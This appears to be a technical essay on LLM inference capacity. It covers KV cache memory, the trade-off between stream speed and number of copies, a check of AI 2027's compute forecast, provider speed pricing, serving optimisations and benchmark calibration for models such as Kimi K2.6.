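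Zhu and colleagues calculated the same trade-off for coding agents. If servers delete a cache after one minute without use, the hit rate can reach 85 percent, and idle caches take up 0.74 times as much memory as active ones. After five minutes the figures are 94 percent and 1.9 times, and after an hour 98.6 percent and about five times. If a rack with room for 2,900 long caches kept idle caches in that memory for an hour, only about 470 streams could be active at once, roughly as many as with no reuse.

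The rack's output would fall much less than the number of streams. By the same ideal arithmetic, 470 streams could still produce about 100,000 tokens per second in total, because each would run at more than 200. Operators can also move idle caches to cheaper memory outside the GPU, though sessions then resume with some delay. A forecaster who counts streams at a fixed speed should say where the idle caches are kept, because this can change the count severalfold.

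A better choice of which caches to delete also helps. Serving software usually deletes the cache that has gone unused for longest, even though its session may be about to resume. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) predicts how long a session will pause from the tool its agent has called, since a file search typically finishes in a fraction of a second and a test suite may run for much longer. In the paper's tests on recorded coding sessions, combining these predictions with a scheduler that favours requests with stored caches cut deletions by a factor of 2 to 2.6.

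The cache also has to be on the hardware that receives the next request. In Microsoft's Deep Research, Arya and colleagues found that calls reused 89 percent of their context when they went to the same deployment as the previous call to that model, and 29 percent when they went to a different deployment in the same region. A fleet that spreads its requests evenly over all its racks may lose most of the benefit of caching.

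Running close to the memory limit is also risky. Huang and Liu ran pairs of tests on a single GPU, with the same simulated agent sessions arriving at the same times, but added a five-minute burst of extra sessions to one test in each pair. In nine of the twelve pairs, only the test with the burst collapsed. Its cache hit rate fell from about 95 percent to about 10 percent and did not recover in the remaining 70 minutes, and throughput dropped by about half. The burst had pushed the sessions' caches beyond the available memory, so each session lost its cache before its next call and had to process its whole context again, which took about 2 seconds instead of 0.15. The delay kept more sessions open at once, which required still more memory.

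The sessions were artificial, so we can't infer from the tests how often commercial services collapse in this way. A second serving program also collapsed, as did a larger model when given sessions with the lengths and timing of real agent sessions, in its case sometimes without any burst. A controller prevented the collapse by admitting new sessions only while the caches of active sessions would fill at most 75 percent of the memory set aside for them, and by suspending sessions when the caches filled more than 95 percent. On a rack with room for 2,900 caches of 128,000 tokens, the 75 percent rule would stop admitting sessions at about 2,100, including those waiting for a tool to finish.

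## Set the speed each stream must have

The fleet counts so far assume that each stream runs at 35 tokens per second, but the same hardware can run a different number of streams at other speeds. By Epoch AI's formula for the standard request, a rack of GB200 chips could serve 19,000 streams of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, 5,000 at 133 or 870 at 767. A claim about how many copies a fleet can run therefore holds only for a particular stream speed.

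In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects a leading AI company at the end of 2027 to use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, which he takes to be 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. But his detailed forecast for the last quarter of 2027, with the same 6 percent, has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. The first forecast has both more copies and more speed, so the two must lie on different curves, because gaining speed along a single curve means running fewer copies. Part of the gap may arise because the detailed figures are averages for the quarter and Dean expects models to shrink quickly.

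### Smaller batches and larger replicas

An operator can speed up each stream by putting fewer streams in the batch, because each step then takes less arithmetic and less reading of KV caches. On the ideal Kimi K2.6 rack, this doesn't reduce total output until the batch falls below about 870 streams. Below that, reading the weights takes up most of each step, so cutting the batch from 870 to 100 raises each stream's speed only from 767 to 1,088 and reduces the rack's output by 84 percent.

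The operator can also spread each replica over more chips, so that each chip has a smaller part of the weights to read and finishes reading sooner. But each chip then calculates only part of each result, and the chips have to combine the parts before the next calculation can start. A typical layer needs four of these exchanges, one after another, and each takes longer in a larger group because the data has to pass through more chips. Beyond a certain group size, adding chips makes the streams slower.

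Erdil adds the exchanges to the step-time model for a dense model with short texts. For a replica of n chips,

step time = 2 × L × r × h × (√n − 1) + the larger of (p × N ÷ (n × B)) and (2 × N × b ÷ (n × C))

Here L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges per layer and h is the time data takes to pass from one chip to the next, about a microsecond (a millionth of a second). As before, the model has N parameters of p bytes each, the batch has b streams, and each chip has bandwidth B and peak arithmetic rate C. The square root appears because operators can cut each weight matrix into a grid, so each exchange involves only one row or column of chips. The factor of 2 appears because data goes round that row or column twice, once to add up the parts and once to distribute the total.

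At the critical batch size, the step time is shortest when

n = (p × N ÷ (L × r × h × B))^(2/3)

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its weights fill 140 GB at 16 bits. If a single H100 could hold the weights, it would take about 42 milliseconds to read them. The 320 exchanges together take 0.32 milliseconds per hop. The formula gives 26 chips. The table shows how speed and cost change with replica size. Every row assumes a full batch of about 300 streams.

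| Chips per replica | Reading the weights | Exchanges | Step time | Tokens per second, each stream | Cost per token (lowest possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 | 7.8 |

For large replicas at their fastest size, the exchanges take about twice as long as reading the weights, so each token takes about three times as much chip time as it would without them. This is Erdil's result that running at the shortest possible step time raises the cost per token to only about three times its minimum. The exact ratio for n chips is 3 − 2 ÷ √n, or 2.6 for 26 chips.

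Erdil warns that real costs vary much more than this because the links between chips have limited bandwidth, which the simple model leaves out. Every stream adds data to each exchange between chips, so an operator who wants high speed has to run a batch well below the critical size, and fewer streams then share each read of the weights.

The simple model does better at predicting the highest speed. It implies that the top speed of dense models falls with the square root of their size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the other two. Erdil notes that speed also rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. He finds that each generation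 of NVIDIA chips from the V100 to the H100 raised the speed available at a fixed cost per token by about 25 percent. A forecaster should therefore expect growing fleets to run many more copies without running each one much faster.

### What the full model adds

Erdil's full model uses the longer delays in NVIDIA's own communication software. Each exchange has a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds, and starting each calculation takes about 4 more. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, so with four exchanges per layer these delays add up to 2.6 milliseconds per step. If a GB200 rack has the same delays as the H100 machines in Erdil's model, no stream can run faster than about 380 tokens per second without speculative decoding, however small the batch. The table adds the 2.6 milliseconds to Epoch AI's formula.

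| Streams on the rack | Tokens per second each, no delays | Rack total, no delays | Tokens per second each, with delays | Rack total, with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 | 32 | 611,000 |
| 5,000 | 133 | 667,000 | 99 | 493,000 |
| 870 | 767 | 667,000 | 254 | 221,000 |
| 300 | 981 | 294,000 | 274 | 82,000 |
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 | 281 | 28,000 |

With the delays included, raising each stream's speed from 32 to 99 tokens per second cuts the rack's output by a fifth, and raising it from 254 to 281 cuts output by 87 percent. All 27,000 racks together could run 513 million streams at the slowest speed in the table or 23 million at 254 tokens per second. These figures are rough because they leave out the part of the delay that grows with the number of chips and assume, as Erdil does, that the chips can't do other work during an exchange.

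Speculative decoding helps most at high speeds, because it can produce several tokens with the delays of a single pass. If the draft model proposes five tokens and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Running the draft model offsets some of the gain. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil finds that speculative decoding raises the commercially best speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per million tokens from $6.54 to $7.33.

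Mixture-of-experts models have two advantages at high speed. With a small batch, the chips read only some of the experts. They also send each token's data only to the chips that hold its experts, so spreading the experts over more chips adds little traffic. Erdil's highest speed for DeepSeek V3 is 215 tokens per second on 14 H100s, compared with 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, even though DeepSeek V3 has more total parameters.

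That top speed is for a single stream that shares the weights with no others. At Erdil's price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $36 per million tokens. With a batch of 247, the preferred size for a commercial service in his model, each stream gets 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens. Moving from that batch to a single stream less than doubles the speed but raises the cost per token about 33-fold, compared with threefold in the simple model.

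At long contexts, slowing the service down saves much less, because a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache reading per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, cache reading for Mistral Large 2 costs $6 per million tokens, which sets a minimum cost at any speed. DeepSeek V3's cache is about a sixth as large, so its minimum is about $1.

Some claims about fast copies assume speeds higher than these curves reach. Amodei's upper figure is 100 times human speed. If a human thinks at ten tokens per second, that means 1,000 tokens per second, and no model in Erdil's H100 results exceeds 215. At the rate Aschenbrenner gives for human inner monologue, 100 times human speed is only 167 tokens per second, which some of those models can reach.

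### The AI 2027 calculation

Dean works out both ends of the curve for 1,000 chips of a type he expects AI companies to design for themselves by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth, as much as 200 H100s. The model has the equivalent of 10 trillion dense parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4 bits.

The fleet runs the most copies when each chip runs its own replica. After the weights and a reserve, each chip has 11 TB left for KV caches. A stream with 20,000 tokens of context takes 25 GB, so 440 streams fit on a chip. Reading the weights and all the caches takes 22 milliseconds and produces one token per stream, so each stream gets 45 tokens per second. Across 1,000 chips, the fleet runs 440,000 copies.

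For the highest speed, ten chips share a replica that serves only ten streams. The chips read about 5.3 TB per step at a combined 7,200 TB/s, which gives each stream 1,350 tokens per second. The 1,000 chips now run 1,000 copies. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, a factor of about 15.

The figure of 25 GB depends on compression, which Dean mentions only in a footnote. He assumes 4-bit values and a tenfold saving from grouped-query attention, which is reasonable, since Kimi K2.6's design saves nearly 30-fold. Without that saving, a cache with his 250 layers and width of 50,000 would take 250 GB at 4 bits or 500 GB at 8 bits, and a chip could hold only 44 or 22 streams. The context of 20,000 tokens is harder to justify for agents that do research. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues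 recorded, the median call reused 119,000 tokens. With 120,000 tokens per stream, the chip would hold 73 streams, or about 200 with compression as strong as Kimi K2.6's.

Dean's "dense-equivalent" parameters also understate the memory some models need. He counts a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion in total as 10 trillion dense-equivalent, but its weights would fill 10 TB instead of 5, leaving room for 240 streams per chip. With a truly dense model, the arithmetic for 440 streams takes about 22 milliseconds even at the chip's full 4-bit rate. Reading from memory takes just as long, so no time is left to process input.

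The calculation for the fast end leaves out delays between chips. Dean says his curves don't fully account for communication, but that he is fairly confident including it wouldn't change them much. We can check this with Erdil's simple equation. The model has 250 layers, so each token needs 1,000 exchanges between chips, one after another. At 1,350 tokens per second, each exchange can take at most 0.74 microseconds, even if reading the weights takes no time. The next table adds Erdil's delay of one microsecond per hop.

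| Setup on 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second each, no delays | Total | Tokens per second each, with delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip per replica, 440 streams | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million | 45 | 20 million |
| 4 chips per replica, 300 streams | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million | 158 | 12 million |
| 10 chips per replica, 10 streams | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million | 198 | 0.2 million |

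With the delays, the setup that would otherwise be fastest runs at about 200 tokens per second instead of 1,350, and total output falls 100-fold instead of 15-fold. Four chips per replica would be faster for ten streams, at about 260 tokens per second. Chips in 2027 may have faster links, and speculative decoding could double or triple the speed, but tripling 260 gives only 780.

The middle row matches Dean's forecast for early 2027, which is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. The delays reduce that speed by about a third, but speculative decoding could make up the loss. Dean's main forecast therefore holds up much better under this check than his fastest case does.

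### What providers charge for speed

The main AI companies sell the same model at several speeds. The table gives prices per million output tokens in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Pricing* and from Anthropic's and Google's price lists, except the fast price for Opus 5, which comes from Anthropic's *Fast mode*.

| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast or priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $50 | $100 |
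| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | $12.50 | $25 | $50 |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | $1.88 | $3.75 | $6.75 |

Google's batch customers may wait up to 24 hours for results. OpenAI and Google also sell a "flex" service at the batch price, and Google aims to answer flex requests within 1 to 15 minutes, according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). For faster output, Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed at twice the price on its newest models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also advertises up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

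These prices support the general shape of the curve, since all three companies charge more for faster service. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner attributes the difference to batch size, with cheap services running large batches and fast ones running small batches. Using these prices to estimate how many streams a fleet could run requires assuming that the price ratio equals the cost ratio. On that assumption, if fast tokens cost twice as much to generate and arrive 2.5 times as quickly, each fast stream takes up five times as much hardware, and a fleet could run a fifth as many streams.

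Anthropic's fast mode shows why a forecaster can't infer a stream's hardware use from its price. Willison (2026) reported at its February launch that fast mode for Opus 4.6 ran 2.5 times as fast at six times the normal price. If the price per token reflected hardware use, each stream would have taken up 15 times as much hardware (2.5 × 6). A launch discount halved the price until 16 February, so this estimate would have doubled when the discount ended. In June, Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens for fast mode on Opus 4.7 and $50 on Opus 4.8. Better software may explain some of that difference, but the price doesn't show how much.

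Fast mode also doubles the price of input tokens, although processing the input takes the same amount of arithmetic at any output speed. Companies can charge more for speed because customers in a hurry will pay it. To make his model match the market in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to customers rises with roughly the cube of its speed.

Discounts for slow service also have other causes. Google runs flex requests on spare off-peak capacity that it can withdraw when other customers need it, so part of the discount reflects idle chips. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) presents Google's flex and priority services as a choice between cost and reliability, so some of the priority price pays for dependable service. A price can at most give an upper limit on cost. Unless OpenAI sells batch tokens at a loss, a million batch output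 tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost it less than $25 to produce, and that limit may apply only to the extra cost of using chips that would otherwise be idle.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

Some chips keep the weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster than a GPU's separate memory but holds far less. This gives them a different curve, with faster but fewer streams. Groq's chips each have up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, about 24 times an H100's, but only about 230 MB of memory. Erdil found that Groq served models two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using NVIDIA chips. The cube-root rule predicts a factor of 2.9.

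Cerebras makes its WSE-3 chip from a whole silicon wafer. Dean lists it with 44 GB of memory, 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth and a cost of $2 million to $3 million. Kimi K2.6 would need 12 of these chips for its weights alone, which would cost $24 million to $36 million. The remaining 28 GB of memory would hold the caches of about 90 standard requests, or of six requests with 128,000 tokens of input each. According to mlechner, OpenAI has used Cerebras hardware to offer a coding model at 1,000 tokens per second.

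Converting these chips into H100s by bandwidth would badly mislead a forecaster counting slow copies. Dean rates one WSE-3 as equal to 5,800 H100s on bandwidth, but the WSE-3 has only about half the memory of a single H100.

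## Replace ideal throughput with measured throughput

The rack totals so far mostly come from formulas in which the batch is always full, no memory is wasted and the chips run at their stated peaks. Real servers fall well short of this. Finn compared theoretical throughput with benchmark results for Llama 70B on several types of chip and found that real systems reached 20 to 50 percent of it. He attributes the gap to overhead in the serving software, chips waiting for data from other chips, calculation programs that don't fully use the chip, and inefficient scheduling.

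The critical batch size also shifts on real hardware. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia et al., 2024) predicts that arithmetic becomes the limit on an A100 at about 200 tokens per step. In its timing tests of Llama 2 70B split over several chips, this happened at 500 to 600 tokens because every step has fixed overhead.

The gap between ideal and measured throughput used to be much larger. Most of the techniques that narrowed it date from 2022 to 2024 and are now ordinary features of serving software. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (Sisodia, 2026) lists nearly all of those described here as features of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The speedups in the original papers mainly reflect how inefficient older software was, and a forecast that starts from a current benchmark usually includes these gains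 already.

### Keeping the batch full

Early serving programs such as NVIDIA's FasterTransformer put requests into a batch and ran it until the last one finished. If 31 requests need 100 tokens each and one needs 1,000, only the long request is still running for the last 900 steps. Over the whole run, an average of only 13 percent of the batch's 32 places are in use.

*Continuous batching*, which the Orca system introduced in 2022, lets requests join and leave the batch between decode steps. After each step, the server replaces finished streams with waiting requests. According to Sisodia, Orca's developers measured its throughput at 36.9 times FasterTransformer's at similar latency when serving GPT-3.

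A full batch also needs memory for every stream's KV cache, and older software wasted much of that memory by reserving one contiguous block for each request, long enough for the longest text the model allowed. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 with 40 GB. After loading the weights, the chip has room to cache 15,700 tokens. If the server reserves 2,048 tokens for every request, only seven requests fit, though the same memory could hold 31 requests averaging 500 tokens each. In the systems they tested, only 20 to 38 percent of the cache memory held actual tokens.

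Their solution, *paging*, which they built into vLLM, works like the memory management of an ordinary computer:

1. The server divides the cache memory into small blocks, by default of 16 tokens each.
2. When a prompt arrives, the server assigns it just enough blocks to hold it.
3. When a stream fills its last block, it gets another free one from anywhere in memory, and the server records the location in a table.
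4. When the stream finishes, its blocks become free for others.

Each stream now wastes less than one block. Looking up the blocks made the attention calculation 20 to 26 percent slower, but the larger batches more than made up for this. Kwon and colleagues measured two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency. Orca's code was not public, so they compared vLLM with their own versions of Orca. On long conversations, vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests per second as even the version that was given the length of every answer in advance.

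The advantage shrank in a test with a 175-billion-parameter model and short requests. The server had so much spare memory that even software that wasted memory could run large batches, so arithmetic speed limited throughput instead.

### Fitting prefill around decode

With continuous batching, new requests arrive while other streams are generating, and their prompts take far longer to process than a decode step. Agrawal and colleagues found that Falcon 180B took about 1,150 milliseconds to process a 4,000-token prompt and about 200 milliseconds for a decode step with 32 streams. If the server stops decoding to process the prompt, every user's text freezes for more than a second. In vLLM at the time, some of these pauses lasted several seconds. An operator who had promised steady output could avoid them only by accepting fewer requests.

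Chunked prefill, which Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 assumes, avoids these pauses. In Agrawal and colleagues' system, Sarathi-Serve, the operator measures how many tokens the hardware can process in one step without exceeding the permitted delay. The server fills each step up to that limit, starting with one token for every active stream and using the rest for the next piece of a waiting prompt. With a limit of 512 tokens and 112 active streams, each step has room for 400 prompt tokens, so a 4,000-token prompt takes ten steps.

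The size of the pieces affects throughput because chips process matrices in fixed-size tiles. In some cases, a piece of 257 tokens took 32 percent longer than one of 256.

Agrawal and colleagues measured capacity, the highest rate of requests a server can sustain while keeping the gaps between tokens short. Their system had 2.6 times the capacity of vLLM at the time for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, and up to 3.7 times for a 34-billion-parameter model on two A100s. For Falcon 180B, spread over two machines, it had up to 5.6 times the capacity.

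These gains are larger than a forecaster should expect in total throughput. On the ideal Kimi K2.6 rack, overlapping prefill with decode raises throughput about 1.7-fold, from 400,000 to 667,000 tokens per second. Much of the measured gain probably comes from meeting latency targets at a higher load, which matters less for a fleet running agents that can tolerate delays.

Other systems split prefill and decode between machines, so that one processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to another, which generates the answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DistServe* with a 13-billion-parameter model on A100s. A chip that did both jobs handled 1.6 requests per second within the latency limits, while one that did only prefill handled 5.6 and one that did only decode handled 10. Two prefill chips and one decode chip can therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per chip,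 about twice the rate of a chip that does both. Across all their tests, the system served up to 7.4 times as many requests as competing systems.

But separation doesn't make either phase faster. If a single chip could alternate between the two jobs at the rates of 5.6 and 10, without either delaying the other, it would handle 3.6 requests per second, slightly more than the 3.3 that separation achieves. Sisodia notes that, according to vLLM's documentation, separating the phases doesn't in itself raise throughput. The direct benefit of separation is control over delays.

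Zhong and colleagues argue that chunked prefill reduces the interference but doesn't eliminate it, and that it makes the chips reread the cache of all earlier chunks for each new one. By their count, a prompt split into ten chunks takes 55 chunk reads instead of 10. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the extra reading but find that arithmetic still limits prefill attention even with small chunks, so the rereading adds little time. Both techniques remain in use.

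The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) describes Splitwise, an early system that used separate machines, as a way to give each phase specialised hardware. Sisodia reports that one Splitwise design gave 1.4 times the throughput at 20 percent lower cost, and another gave 2.35 times the throughput at the same cost and power.

*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform Moonshot AI uses for its own service, which has separate prefill and decode clusters and stores KV caches in the servers' ordinary memory and on their disks. Throughput rose by 525 percent in some simulations with long texts, while under real workloads the platform handled 75 percent more requests. A forecaster who used the simulated figure would expect more than three times the throughput that the real service delivered.

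### Speculative decoding helps small batches most

These techniques bring a server closer to the throughput that the step-time model allows. Speculative decoding raises that limit, as long as reading from memory is the bottleneck. It doesn't speed up prefill, so Epoch AI estimates that a threefold gain in decode raises total throughput only 1.6- to 2-fold.

The gain from speculative decoding shrinks as the batch grows. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that a small batch leaves arithmetic units idle, so checking draft tokens that turn out to be wrong adds almost no time, but in a large batch these checks take time away from useful work. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) measured this for EAGLE-3, a leading method, on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives throughput relative to ordinary decoding at the same batch size.

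| Batch size | School maths problems | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 1.14 | 1.04 |

*AgentSpec* (2026) tested EAGLE-3 with coding agents on another 8-billion-parameter model. EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding with one stream, but slower once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. This limit is far below a dense model's critical batch size, which is around 300 on recent chips, because each stream now adds several tokens to every step. With 32 streams and eight tokens each, the chip processes 256 tokens at once.

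Published speedups should therefore be reported with their batch sizes. According to *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026), most evaluations use a batch size of one, or other simplified conditions, whereas the batch size on a real server depends on how many requests arrive.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) points out that they rarely reach the arithmetic limit, so speculative decoding can help them even in large batches. For example, when Kimi K2.6 serves 300 streams and checks six tokens per stream, each step processes 1,800 tokens, far fewer than the 9,800 at which arithmetic becomes the limit for decoding. The chips are already reading almost every expert's weights, so the extra tokens add almost no reading.

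With a single stream, the same model may gain little. If the router chooses experts independently for each token, six tokens need about 46 experts per layer instead of 8, and the chips read about 64 GB instead of 16. A step that produces three or four tokens then reads no less data per token than producing them one at a time. It still spreads the fixed delays in each step over several tokens, and real routers may send neighbouring tokens to some of the same experts, which would reduce the reading.

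However, the figure of 9,800 leaves out input processing. If a server uses its idle arithmetic units for prefill, as Epoch AI assumes, it has little capacity left to check drafts. Speculative decoding is therefore most useful where the server can reuse most of its input or customers pay for high speed.

### Spreading experts over more chips

A group of chips can also divide a model's experts among them. Each chip handles attention for its own streams, sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and collects the results. If four GB200 chips share Kimi K2.6, each holds 125 GB of weights and has 61 GB left for caches. If sixteen chips share it, each holds 31 GB and has 155 GB left. Each chip in the larger group can then serve about 2.5 times as many streams as a chip in the smaller one, with a quarter as many weights to read at each step.

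Spreading experts over more chips raises the throughput limit per chip if the links between the chips are fast enough. SemiAnalysis reports that spreading the experts of Kimi K2.5, the previous version of the model, over up to 16 chips for decode raised peak throughput from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per chip. The gain depends on the rack as well as the software. In a comparison using DeepSeek R1, the links in a GB200 rack allowed groups of 32 chips, while servers with eight B200 chips were limited to groups of eight.

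### Why the gains do not multiply

Multiplying the largest gains reported for continuous batching, paging, chunked prefill and separate machines gives 36.9 × 4 × 5.6 × 7.4, or about 6,100. A server would have to start at less than 0.02 percent of its limit to improve that much.

Some of the techniques remove the same waste. Chunked prefill and running prefill and decode on separate machines both stop long prompts from delaying other streams, so a server that uses one has less to gain from the other. Removing one bottleneck also brings the server closer to the next. For example, paging permits larger batches, which leave less idle arithmetic capacity for speculative decoding to use.

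The gains also depend on the workload. Sisodia describes tests of llm-d, open-source software that chooses a server for each request, partly by where the request's earlier text is cached. Compared with assigning requests to servers in turn, llm-d processed 2.9 times as much input per second for code generation and twice as much for business software. It made almost no difference for a reasoning workload, in which decode was the bottleneck.

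To compare such methods on a common scale, *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured 54 configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model on three types of GPU. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 cut the time per token to between 61 and 65 percent of its 16-bit value, whereas halving the data read should ideally cut it to 50 percent. Storing them at 4 bits cut it to 53 percent on an H100 and 34 percent on the much cheaper L4, against an ideal of 25 percent.

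They also tried an 8-bit KV cache, in the simplest form vLLM offered. The model answered none of 200 maths questions correctly, but throughput looked normal, so a benchmark that measured only speed would not have revealed the failure. They note that a cache with properly calibrated scaling may avoid the problem. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 assumes 8-bit caches, so it depends on operators avoiding this failure.

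### Epoch AI's calibration

A forecaster can't measure each source of loss separately for a future fleet. Epoch AI instead added three corrections to its ideal model and chose their values to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on NVIDIA chips. The runs come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of serving benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. The best fit was

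- 65 percent of the stated peak for arithmetic
- 30 percent of the stated peak for memory bandwidth
- 5 milliseconds of fixed delay per step

The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also covers the time chips spend exchanging data, which Epoch AI doesn't model separately. The fixed delay covers communication, scheduling and uneven use of the experts. The fit gives a single bandwidth figure and a single delay for all hardware, although real values vary.

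Before these corrections, the model overestimated the throughput of the test runs five-fold on average. Epoch AI's estimate for a full GB200 rack falls much less, from an ideal of 610,000 or 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. Epoch AI gives both ideal figures, but the difference between them is too small to matter. Why is the correction for the rack only about 1.6-fold when the average is five-fold?

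We can see the reason by applying the three values to the simple formula for the standard request. The time for a batch of b requests was the larger of 1.5 × b milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × b milliseconds of data movement. Now it is

time = 5,000 + the larger of (1.5 × b ÷ 0.65) and ((869 + 0.5 × b) ÷ 0.30)

where the 5,000 milliseconds are the fixed delay over 1,000 decode steps.

| Streams on the rack | Ideal speed of each (tokens per second) | Ideal total | Corrected speed of each | Corrected total | Ideal ÷ corrected |
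|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 | 124 | 12,000 | 8.8 |
| 870 | 767 | 667,000 | 107 | 93,000 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 133 | 667,000 | 60 | 302,000 | 2.2 |
| 10,200 | 65 | 667,000 | 35 | 357,000 | 1.9 |
| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 | 20 | 389,000 | 1.7 |

With few streams, fixed delays and slow reading take up most of the time, and the ideal formula is wrong by a factor of seven or more. With many streams, arithmetic takes longest, so the 65 percent matters most. Epoch AI's estimate loses so little because it uses very large batches.

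The critical batch size also rises, from 870 to about 4,500, because real chips fall further short of their peak bandwidth than of their peak arithmetic throughput. Agrawal and colleagues' measurements on the A100 also showed an increase.

At 35 tokens per second per stream, this formula gives 357,000 tokens per second for the rack, slightly below Epoch AI's 400,000. Speculative decoding can explain the difference. If each step produces three tokens, the fixed delay per request falls by two thirds, and the formula gives about 408,000. At Epoch AI's 400,000 tokens per second, the rack runs about 11,400 streams, while the ideal formula gives 19,000.

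This estimate still extrapolates beyond the tests. Epoch AI notes that even the highest-throughput tests of the model were much smaller than the full rack it assumes. The fit therefore relies on the corrections staying the same at batch sizes that no test reached.

### Reading a public benchmark

We can check the estimate against InferenceX measurements of Kimi K2.6 itself. The next table gives late-2026 results at 4-bit precision for the same standard request, on racks of GB200 and newer GB300 chips. The GB200 figures come from SemiAnalysis and the GB300 figures from its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison*.

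| Speed of each stream | GB200, tokens per second per chip | GB300, tokens per second per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 to 64 tokens per second | 8,980 | 10,203 | 14% |
| 103 | 1,545 | 1,685 | 9% |
| 141 to 143 | 733 | 731 | none |

These figures appear to count input as well as output tokens. A standard request has nine tokens in total for every output token, so 8,980 tokens per second per chip means about 1,000 output tokens per second per chip, or 72,000 for a rack. SemiAnalysis reports about 1,203 requests in progress during the same test. At 64 output tokens per second each, they would produce about 77,000 per second, which roughly matches the 72,000 estimate.

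Someone who mistook the 8,980 figure for output tokens would calculate 647,000 output tokens per rack. That nearly matches Epoch AI's ideal figure, so the mistake would look like proof that real servers reach ideal throughput.

The measured throughput of 72,000 tokens per second is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's corrected figure of 400,000. Part of the difference is speed, since Epoch AI allows streams to run at 35 tokens per second and the measured streams ran at 64. But at 64 tokens per second, the corrected formula still allows about 4,600 streams, or 295,000 tokens per second in total, which is four times the measured throughput. With 1,203 streams, the formula gives 101 tokens per second each, whereas SemiAnalysis measured 64.

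The measured peak for Kimi K2.5 is somewhat better, at 12,587 tokens per second per chip, which converts in the same way to about 100,000 output tokens per second for a rack. A forecaster should treat 400,000 as an estimate of what a very well-run rack might do with huge batches, and 70,000 to 100,000 as what testers have shown with public software. The measured range is enough for 2,000 to 2,900 streams at 35 tokens per second each. The largest AI companies may do better with private software, but they don't publish comparable tests.

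The GB300's small advantage is consistent with the step-time model. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 and a 50 percent higher stated 4-bit peak, but its bandwidth is the same, so it gains nothing at high stream speeds, where bandwidth and fixed delays limit performance. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* lists the cost for a large cloud company that owns the chips as $1.86 per hour for a GB200 and $2.31 for a GB300. At those costs, the GB200 produces cheaper tokens at all three speeds.

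The result is the opposite for DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis found that when serving this model at medium speeds, the GB300 delivered 2.31 times as much throughput per dollar as the GB200, because its extra memory allowed an arrangement of prefill and decode chips that didn't fit on the GB200. It is therefore not safe to assume that a comparison of two chips on one model holds for another.

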